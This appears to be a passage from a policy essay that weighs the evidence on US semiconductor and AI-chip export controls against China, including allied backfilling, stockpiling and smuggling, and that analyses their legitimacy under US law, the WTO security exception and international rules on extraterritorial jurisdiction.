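American toolmakers expected heavy losses too. Lam Research told investors in October 2022 that the new rule would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But Lam found other buyers in China. Its Chinese revenue rose from about $4.4 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2024, based on figures in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025).

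*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, combined the accounts of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA and showed that their revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. In fiscal 2025 the three still earned nearly $19 billion in China, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis relayed in Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. These companies lost particular customers and some growth because of the controls, but not the Chinese market as a whole.

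Forecasts of much larger losses assume much broader controls. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete break in semiconductor trade with China and estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese, Japanese and Chinese companies would together gain about $71 billion. It is plausible that foreign firms could replace nearly all American sales of ordinary chips, but not of Nvidia's best processors. Long also argues that lost revenue would reduce research spending, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation from the controls so far.

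### Did Japanese and Dutch companies fill the gap?

Bonnet and colleagues give the main statistical evidence for backfilling. For four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023, they compared exports of the affected products to China with exports that the controls did not affect. Equipment exports from the other producing countries rose by an average of 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 65 percent for Japan and 139 percent for the EU. In a summary, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026), they concluded that unilateral controls "may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them".

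Their own results cast some doubt on this backfilling, because they found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so on average there was no gap for others to fill. Much of the European increase was also probably in lithography, which no American company could have supplied. Lithography machines made up 99 percent of the chipmaking equipment that China imported from the Netherlands in 2022, according to Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*. An extra ASML machine may help a Chinese factory expand and so undermine the US controls, but it does not replace an American product. Japan's 65 percent is a better measure of backfilling, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials.

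Hayakawa's 2024 study found almost the reverse for the first year after the October 2022 rule.

| | Hayakawa | Bonnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | September 2023 | August 2024 |
| US equipment exports to China | Down 63 percent | No significant change |
| Japanese equipment exports to China | No significant change | Up 65 percent |
| Dutch or EU equipment exports to China | Down, after allowing for a rush of orders in 2023 | Up 139 percent |

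The extra year of data in one study could explain part of the conflict. American toolmakers may have lost sales to advanced factories at first, then made up for them by selling more to factories producing older chips. Lam's accounts fit that explanation. The two studies also used different comparison products and statistical methods, which may also contribute to the conflict. Hayakawa's result for the Netherlands is fragile because the fall is significant only when he separates out the months from April 2023, when Chinese buyers were hurrying to order before the allied controls began.

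The House Select Committee had better data than the economists because the five largest toolmakers gave it their sales by customer. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were on one of three US government lists at the time of sale fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

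These figures imply that the American companies lost about $1 billion in yearly sales to listed customers, while the two foreign companies gained at least $2.8 billion. Most of the foreign sales were ASML's and had no American equivalent. If Tokyo Electron's sales grew at the same rate as the combined total, it gained about $800 million, which would mean nearly complete backfilling of the lost American sales.

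However, some of the tripling comes from relabelling existing customers, because the lists grew during the period. Yangtze Memory, a large memory chipmaker, joined the Entity List in December 2022, so Tokyo Electron's sales to it count as restricted in 2024 but not in most of 2022. The same relabelling should have raised the American figure, which makes its fall more striking.

American companies also made up for lost sales to listed customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to customers already on the lists fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, its sales to the larger group of companies that were on the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, because companies not yet listed bought much more. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspected that some of these were stand-ins for the listed ones, but it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law. No allied government could have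 prevented those sales, because the United States had not yet listed the buyers.

### Before and after the allied controls

Japan's controls began nine and a half months after the American rule, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after it. Japanese and Dutch exports rose more after the allied controls began than before. If the absence of those controls had caused the backfilling, exports should have risen during the gap and fallen afterwards.

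| | October 2022 to summer 2023 | After the allied controls |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese equipment exports to China | No significant change before a rush from April 2023 | Up about 75 percent relative to comparable exports, August to December 2023 |
| Dutch lithography exports to China | Lower at first, then a rush | A sharp rise until the end of 2023 |
| China's share of the immersion lithography machines ASML sold | 26 percent in fiscal 2022, 45 percent in fiscal 2023 | 70 percent in fiscal 2024 |

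The figure for Japan comes from Hayakawa and colleagues, who compared exports to China with exports to the 42 countries covered by Japan's general licence. Exports to Taiwan, one of those countries, were falling at the time, which makes the increase in exports to China look larger. Bonnet and colleagues found the same pattern over a longer period. They linked the US controls of October 2022 to a 28 percent rise in other countries' equipment exports, and those of late 2023 to a 74 percent rise.

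One explanation is stockpiling. Japan published its draft rules on 31 March 2023, almost four months before they took effect, and the Dutch government let ASML ship some newly restricted machines until the end of the year. Bonnet and colleagues found that the rise in foreign exports became clear about eight months after a control. For the October 2022 controls, that was June 2023, when Chinese buyers were rushing to order. According to CSIS, the chief executives of ASML and ASM International both said in July 2024 that Chinese customers needed time to "digest" what they had bought, so many machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

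Stockpiling should reduce China's later purchases of machines, and there are some signs that it has. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but was nearly a third for the whole of 2025. Japan's exports of manufacturing equipment to China fell 2.3 percent to just under $14 billion, according to a 2026 business white paper cited by TIMEWELL, a Japanese consultancy. That is a small decline if China had already bought years of supplies.

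Chinese subsidies are another confounding factor. The latest round of China's main state chip fund raised at least $48 billion, according to the House committee, and new factories need machines regardless of US policy. Many of those factories make older chips, which neither the American nor the allied rules were meant to stop. Total machine imports can therefore rise even when the controls block every machine they cover.

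The comparison is more useful for individual products. Chinese orders for two of ASML's newer immersion models fell to zero in 2024, after the Netherlands restricted them. Orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled that year, before the Netherlands required a licence to ship it anywhere in China. Japanese exports of physical vapour deposition machines fell by about two-thirds after Japan's controls began. The US company Applied Materials dominated that category, so Chinese buyers had few other suppliers left.

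These cases support the Act's premise that joint controls are more effective, but only for the machines the controls covered. Buyers switched to the next best model still on sale. How many fewer machines China would have obtained if Japan and the Netherlands had imposed their controls in October 2022 cannot be estimated from these figures, because buyers would have had no warning and less time to stockpile.

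### Chinese-made machines

Chinese toolmakers increased their share of the domestic market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, according to the House committee. CSIS puts the 2023 share between 9.6 and 15 percent, depending on the source. By either estimate, the domestic share was still small compared with imports. Chinese companies had not produced a commercially viable immersion lithography machine by October 2025, though SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype.

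The boom in Chinese chipmaking tools began before the controls. A Chinese government plan from 2015 set targets for replacing foreign tools, including a domestic immersion lithography machine by 2025. Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. CSIS found that research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers had grown very quickly since 2015 but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 rule had caused the boom, that spending should have grown faster after the rule took effect.

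CSIS gives two possible explanations for the slowdown. The controls of 2022 and 2023 may have hurt Chinese toolmakers by cutting off American parts and expertise, or Chinese factories may have bought fewer domestic tools while they stockpiled foreign ones. The data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts and may be among the biggest spenders.

Fear of future controls did change behaviour. In 2019 Yangtze Memory began to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US control applied to it at the time. The project occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. The company was reacting to the US government's action against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, the year before. A control can therefore create competitors among companies it does not cover, and studies that compare covered companies with uncovered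 ones will miss part of the effect.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier case. In 2006 BIS proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods that could help China's military. It dropped 18 of them after a review and restricted the rest in 2007. This allowed an unusually good comparison between Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods and those that had imported only the dropped ones.

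Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average, and imports from all countries by 55 percent. Other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. But BIS considered foreign availability, among other factors, when it decided which goods to drop, so those it kept were probably harder to buy elsewhere. The result fits the Act's distinction between items that are widely available abroad and items that are not.

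The affected companies also raised their research spending by 49 percent. Their Chinese suppliers applied for more than four times as many patents related to the restricted goods. These applications show effort more clearly than success, because a company can apply for a patent without having a working product. The same control can deny China a product for several years and give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own.

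### Machines and chips that arrive through third countries

China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest level since 2017, according to Chinese customs data cited in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. That year, equipment imports from Singapore rose 17 percent to $5.7 billion, and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

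These figures may include legal sales as well as evasion, because American toolmakers have their own factories in Southeast Asia. Lam, for example, can legally build a machine in Malaysia and sell it to an unrestricted Chinese factory. Customs data cannot separate such sales from those of a trader who hides the real buyer. Direct trade is a poor measure of American sales in China, where the three big American toolmakers earned more than nine times the direct import figure.

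The same problem affects the evidence for backfilling. Bonnet and colleagues count Singapore among the third countries whose equipment exports rose, but some of that equipment probably came from American companies. Their main result held when they tested for rerouted trade, but those tests cannot show who owned the factories.

For equipment, the risk of diversion may be greater inside China than on the way there. Many tools can make both older and advanced chips, and American rules block their sale only to certain factories. A company making older chips can legally buy a tool and then pass it to an advanced factory. The House committee described this risk but did not measure how often such transfers happen.

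Smuggling matters more for AI chips than for chipmaking equipment because the chips are small and valuable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling. Allied controls would help only if they included better checks in the countries that smugglers use. Most of those countries do not make chipmaking equipment or belong to the group the United States negotiated with.

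### How much the chip controls held back Chinese AI

The evidence that the controls denied China something is stronger for AI chips, which had no equal Chinese substitute in 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares the American thresholds with the chips on the market each year. The rules in force in 2025 limited exports to a level of performance that new chips had surpassed in 2020. A later relaxation raised the limit to a level surpassed in 2024. These estimates assume that nobody evades the controls and that no foreign company sells a comparable chip, and they leave out memory.

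China's own production was far too small to make up the difference. The US government estimated Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the House committee also cited an outside estimate of 800,000. American companies were expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many two to four times as powerful as Huawei's. Even the higher estimate for Huawei is less than 6 percent of the American number. But the comparison exaggerates China's shortage, because Chinese developers also used Nvidia chips they had bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad.

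The House committee also found that China's capacity to make advanced processors had grown only a little since the first restrictions on SMIC in 2020. It partly credited the earlier Dutch restriction on EUV machines, which Chinese factories most needed to make substitutes for the restricted chips. The chip controls looked effective partly because of another government's action, so this part of the American success is weak evidence for acting alone.

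Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Months later, DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported training cost. A Brookings Institution commentary cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

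DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. The company trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the October 2022 thresholds and could legally sell to China for another year. Hayakawa found that exports from Taiwan in the customs category that includes such processors rose after the United States restricted Nvidia's best chips, and attributed the rise to the weaker versions. DeepSeek's results show that the first thresholds left a useful chip on sale, but not how the company would have done with only the chips that later rules allowed. Efficient methods also help developers who have plenty of chips, so having more chips is still an advantage.

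Estimates of the overall gap in computing power depend on very incomplete data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that its records cover only 10 to 20 percent of China's total computing performance, based on a market estimate of that total. Chinese owners of supercomputers may have become more secretive after earlier announcements led to American restrictions.

Since 2025 Beijing has resisted purchases of the H20 and H200, which has made the effect of the controls even harder to isolate. If Chinese developers are short of chips in 2026, their own government is partly responsible.

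## Three senses in which the chip restrictions could be legitimate

A control can keep chips out of China even if the United States had no right to impose it. People who call the chip restrictions illegitimate may mean that US law did not authorise them, that international law forbade them, or that the affected governments and companies had no good reason to accept them.

The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory could be legitimate in one sense and not in another. BIS required licences for memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea and sell to Chinese customers. The rule is probably legal under US law, because Congress gave BIS broad powers. Its legality under international law is doubtful, because countries mostly make law for their own territory and nationals, and here the seller, the buyer and the factory are all foreign. South Korea might accept the rule anyway if its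 government feared Chinese weapons as much as the US government does, or resent it even if an international court upheld it.

### Departing from a declared policy

BIS probably had legal authority for the chip rules, and courts have little power to review them. But it acted without the coordination that Congress had declared to be US policy. Congress wrote that controls "should" be coordinated, and "should" usually sets a default that officials may depart from when they have a reason. On that reading, BIS can lawfully act alone but ought to explain why, whereas it would not have to explain itself if the declaration were only advice.

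An explanation from BIS matters more here than in most areas of regulation, because companies have few other ways to challenge a rule. BIS explained its 2022 and 2023 rules, but not its H20 letter of April 2025. A defender could say that BIS answers to Congress, which has had notice of the rules and has not told BIS to stop acting unilaterally. That is a good reply to the charge that officials defied Congress, but it is less useful as a reply to a Korean company, which has no representative in Congress.

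In the statement of policy in section 4811, Congress made American leadership in science and technology part of national security. China cited the section in a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as evidence that the United States uses export controls to preserve an economic lead, according to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026).

### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

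China opened its WTO case against the restrictions, DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip rule. China relies mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's central treaty on trade in goods. Article XI of the GATT forbids most limits on exports other than duties and taxes. Article I requires each member to treat the others as well as it treats its most favoured partner. A licence requirement that stops sales to China but not to Japan appears to break both articles.

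Jaffe nevertheless calls the question close, because GATT members and WTO panels have never found that export controls violate these articles. In 1949 the members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American controls with little explanation.

China also objected that the controls were unilateral. It counted 2,800 items on the US control list, against about 1,800 under international agreements, and accused the United States of using extraterritorial rules to make other WTO members "follow suit". But the GATT has no express exception for controls agreed by a group of suppliers, so coordination would not have made the controls safer from challenge at the WTO. If Japan and the Netherlands had joined in on the first day, the controls would have been closer to the Act's preference for multilateral controls, but China could have brought similar claims against all three countries.

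China's complaint had not reached a panel of adjudicators when Jaffe's article appeared. A complaining government must first request consultations, and can ask for a panel if these fail. China had revised its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, after the United States introduced new controls in December 2024.

A WTO ruling might do China little good. TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) noted that some disputes never end because the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body. If the United States lost before a panel, it could appeal to that body, which has no judges. China also restricts exports on security grounds and may not want a precedent that other countries could use against it.

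The US government denies that the WTO can decide the matter. Even in the letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the consultations, Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review" in the WTO's dispute system. The US refused to let Russia join, citing the invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023).

### How panels have read the security exception

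The American position rests on Article XXI(b) of the GATT, which the Jean Monnet Program (2025) reprints in its teaching materials. The article lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations. The first is action relating to nuclear materials. The second is action relating to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods carried on directly or indirectly "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The third is action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

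The United States reads "which it considers" as leaving the whole decision to the government that invokes the exception. Panels have disagreed with this reading. They let a government define its own security interests and choose its measures, provided it acts in good faith and the measures are plausibly linked to those interests. But they decide for themselves whether a war or emergency exists. The table shows the results in the main cases Jaffe reviews.

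| Case | Measure | Result under the security exception |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | Accepted, because the armed conflict was an emergency |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Obstacles to Qataris enforcing their intellectual property rights | Accepted |
| The same case | Refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari programmes | Rejected, for lack of a plausible link to security |
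| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the United States, December 2022 | Duties on steel and aluminium | Rejected, because the United States had not shown an emergency |
| Hong Kong against the United States, December 2022 | A requirement to label Hong Kong goods as made in China | Rejected for the same reason |

China filed its chip complaint three days after the date of the steel report, so it had recent evidence that a panel might reject an American security defence. *United States–Origin Marking Requirement* reports that the panel in the Hong Kong case followed the approach of earlier panels. That panel described an emergency as a situation "of the utmost gravity", involving a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

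Kim (2025) reads the rulings as limiting the exception to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations. The Hong Kong panel's wording is slightly less strict because it includes a near-breakdown in relations. The chip controls would be hard to justify on either reading. President Biden met President Xi in Bali five weeks after the first chip rule, and the trade truce since then makes an emergency even harder to show.

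Jaffe thinks the United States would do better with the clause on military supplies, which no panel has yet interpreted. He draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who would ask how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, which helps the American case.

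Most AI chips go to civilian buyers, which makes Article XXI(b)(ii) of the GATT difficult to apply. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* treats semiconductors as the clearest example of this problem. A Chinese video company does not buy processors "for the purpose of" supplying the army, even if the army might later obtain them. The United States would have to rely on China's policy of military-civil fusion to connect the company's purchase to the army. Czechoslovakia warned in 1949 that "practically everything" can add to a country's war potential, and a clause that covered every such item would leave little of the GATT's limits on export controls. The clause fits a ban on sales to military buyers much better than a ban on sales to a whole country.

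Maruyama (2023), a former general counsel to the US Trade Representative, proposed a way around the dispute. The WTO would stop judging security claims and let governments protect their security as they saw fit, but any member harmed by a security measure could immediately retaliate with trade barriers of its own. Retaliation favours large economies, though. China can hurt the United States in response to a chip rule, as it did in December 2024 by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to it, but Malaysia cannot.

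### Regulating foreign-made goods

Even a full American victory at the WTO might not settle whether the United States may regulate a sale between two foreign companies. That depends mainly on customary international law, the body of rules that states come to accept through long practice. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* separates the authority to make law for people, property or conduct from the authority to enforce it. To make law for something abroad, a state needs a "genuine connection" to it. The accepted connections include:

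- territory, when the conduct happens inside the state;
- effects, when conduct abroad does substantial harm inside it;
- nationality, when the person acting, or in some cases the victim, is its national;
- the protective principle, when conduct abroad threatens the state's security or other vital interests.

Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, applied the traditional categories of jurisdiction to the October 2022 rule and found most of it lawful. The limits on exports from the United States are based on territory, and the limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories are based on nationality. But Dodge found that the foreign direct product rules fit none of the categories, and doubted that a technology's origin is a genuine connection to the United States.

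European governments had taken the same view of the Soviet pipeline controls. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) called the American rules "unlawful under international law" and argued that they conflicted with both the territorial and the nationality principles. A turbine has no nationality, so American technology inside it does not make its European owner subject to American law.

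Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, defends the newer rules in principle. The protective principle covers the national security reasons the US government has consistently given since 2020, but not the foreign policy reasons it gave in 1982. Voetelink still finds the 2022 rules on China hard to fit under the principle, because developing AI is "a far cry" from the usual examples, espionage and counterfeiting. He also warns that a state can abuse the principle by defining its security too broadly.

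The protective principle probably supports a rule against supplying a Chinese supercomputer that designs nuclear weapons. It gives much less support to a rule against selling a deposition machine to a commercial factory, because several more steps separate that sale from any threat to the United States.

How other states react also matters, because their practice makes customary law. Dodge pointed out in 2023 that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested against the chip rules, as Europe had in 1982. If states go on accepting such rules, the origin of technology could become a recognised basis for regulation. But these governments were negotiating exemptions, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. The Netherlands and the EU have since objected to the MATCH Act, which makes it harder for the United States to rely on that silence.

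The dispute could also affect US law. Voetelink considers the direct product rules permissible under US law because Congress clearly meant export controls to apply abroad. A company could reply that the Act covers only items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and that American courts try to read unclear statutes consistently with international law. The company would probably lose, given how much a challenger must prove. An allied government has almost nowhere to bring the claim, since the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

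### Why others might accept a unilateral control

Casey points out that export controls depend on companies and their employees seeing them as legitimate, partly because employees may report illegal sales. Compliance alone does not show that a company sees the controls this way. A toolmaker that thinks a rule is unjustified may still obey it because it cannot do without American parts.

Those who defend acting alone often start by arguing that the restrictions were urgent because advanced chips were about to help China's military, talks with allies would take months and might leak, and Chinese buyers would stockpile in the meantime. If all three claims are true, waiting would have done harm that no later agreement could undo, and an ally with the same aim had reason to forgive the lack of consultation.

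The stockpiling premise is weaker for chips than for machines. The US government notified Nvidia and AMD at the end of August 2022 of restrictions on selling their high-end processors to China, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. With those sales already restricted, officials risked less by talking to allies about chips for a few more weeks, though surprise still mattered for machines in October.

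Acting first may also persuade others. Allies are unlikely to give up sales to China while American companies keep theirs, so the United States had to show that it would give up sales too. Japan and the Netherlands then followed, but they also knew that BIS could regulate their toolmakers directly, so it is hard to say how much the American example contributed. South Korea had announced no matching control on memory by December 2024, despite the same example.

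Governments are most likely to follow an example when they share its purpose. Three weeks before the October rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States, which had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". A Dutch or Japanese official could share the aim of slowing Chinese weapons programmes without wanting to make sacrifices for an American lead. Casey describes a similar split in the Cold War, when Western European governments preferred narrow controls on goods with clear military uses and resisted what some called "economic warfare".

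Finally, Russia can veto measures at Wassenaar, and no government has much reason to respect a procedure that lets an adversary block measures against that adversary's partner. This is a persuasive reason to bypass Wassenaar, but not to bypass Japan. Casey quotes a former official who found the existing system "either too slow, too compromised, or too limited", but even that official wanted a new regime, which would still need partners.

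### Why they might refuse

The most common objection is that allies will lose trust in the United States. Allied governments expect it to consult them on matters that affect their industries. If it announces a control first and threatens their companies afterwards, they learn that it treats consultation as optional, and they may share less information or buy fewer American parts. But European governments were furious about the pipeline controls in 1982 and still cooperated in CoCom for another decade. Trust can evidently survive one such dispute, though it may not survive a series of them, and nobody has measured the damage so far.

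A related complaint is that the controls burden people who had no say in them. American executives and engineers in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work after the October 2022 rule. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix needed one-year American licences for their operations in China. The usual reply is that every security rule burdens somebody, and that no company has a right to supply a foreign military. BIS also invited comments after issuing the controls and changed some of its definitions.

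That reply works fairly well for American companies, which can lobby the government that regulates them. A Korean company normally relies on its own government to weigh its interests against national security. When BIS overrides that government's decision, the company loses this protection and has only the right to send comments to BIS.

The objection from precedent is that if the United States may regulate foreign goods because they contain its technology, other countries can claim the same power. China claimed a similar power in October 2025, when its Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China. The requirement applied if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of a product's value, or if the manufacturer had used certain Chinese rare earth technology. China suspended the measures for a year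 in November, as part of its truce with the United States.

The Chinese rules closely resembled the two American methods of regulating foreign goods, counting domestic content and tracing domestic technology. The Chinese threshold of 0.1 percent was far lower than the 25 percent the United States ordinarily applied to goods bound for China, but BIS had gone lower still in 2023, when it claimed authority over some ASML machines if they contained any controlled American parts.

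China might have done this without an American example. Dodge noted in 2023 that China already applied its laws abroad on the same legal bases for which it criticised the United States. But whatever China's motives were, the American precedent weakens US objections. US officials can still argue that China's rules were too broad, since they affected trade with the whole world, but they can hardly argue that no country may require licences for foreign goods because of what went into them. If both systems were in force, a Dutch toolmaker might need permission from The Hague, Washington and Beijing to ship one machine.

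### Security claims and the licensing reversals

Every argument for imposing the restrictions without other countries' agreement assumes that the danger is serious enough to justify doing so. Officials cast doubt on that assumption in 2025 and 2026 when they relaxed restrictions in return for something else.

According to Jaffe, the Trump administration agreed to pause the affiliates rule in exchange for China easing its controls on critical minerals. Some of those minerals have military uses, so the government could say that it gave up one security measure to gain another. The exchange suggests that officials valued the rule less than the minerals, but it does not show that they invented the security interest.

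Revenue is harder to defend as a reason for licensing the chips. The government's case is slightly stronger for the H20, because it agreed to license that chip a month before it settled on a payment, so money was probably not the original reason. For the H200, however, President Trump announced the permission and the 25 percent share together.

The payments may be illegal under US law even though the controls are legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and section 4815 of the Act bars fees for considering a licence application. Collecting the H200 share as a tariff, when the chips enter the United States for testing, may avoid both problems.

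The administration argues that selling an older chip serves American security because Chinese developers who buy from Nvidia keep writing software for American hardware, and Huawei loses revenue that would help it improve. BIS accordingly cited American leadership in AI when it relaxed the H200 policy, and it limited how many chips each exporter could ship. Trump left Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of the deal. On this view, the government loosened its restrictions as Chinese products improved, which a law concerned with foreign availability should encourage.

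This answer is coherent and largely preserves the case for restricting the newest chips. Whether it holds for the H200 depends on how good and how plentiful Huawei's chips are. It is also hard to reconcile with the legal defence of the controls. China's complaint at the WTO is that the United States uses security as a cover for preserving its technological leadership, and BIS has now given leadership as its reason for a licensing decision. The protective principle covers threats to security, not the market share of American companies. The more the government explains its choices by commercial advantage, the closer it comes to the position that European governments rejected in 1982.

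The reversals also make it harder to ask allies for sacrifices. Chow noted in July 2026 that Congress was moving to tighten chip controls while the administration was loosening some of them. Under the MATCH Act, ASML might have to stop repairing older machines in listed Chinese factories while Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to Chinese customers. The security argument for treating the two differently is that a working machine keeps producing chips for years. But a Dutch minister would have to make that argument to ASML's employees while the US government collected a quarter of the price of each H200 sold to China.
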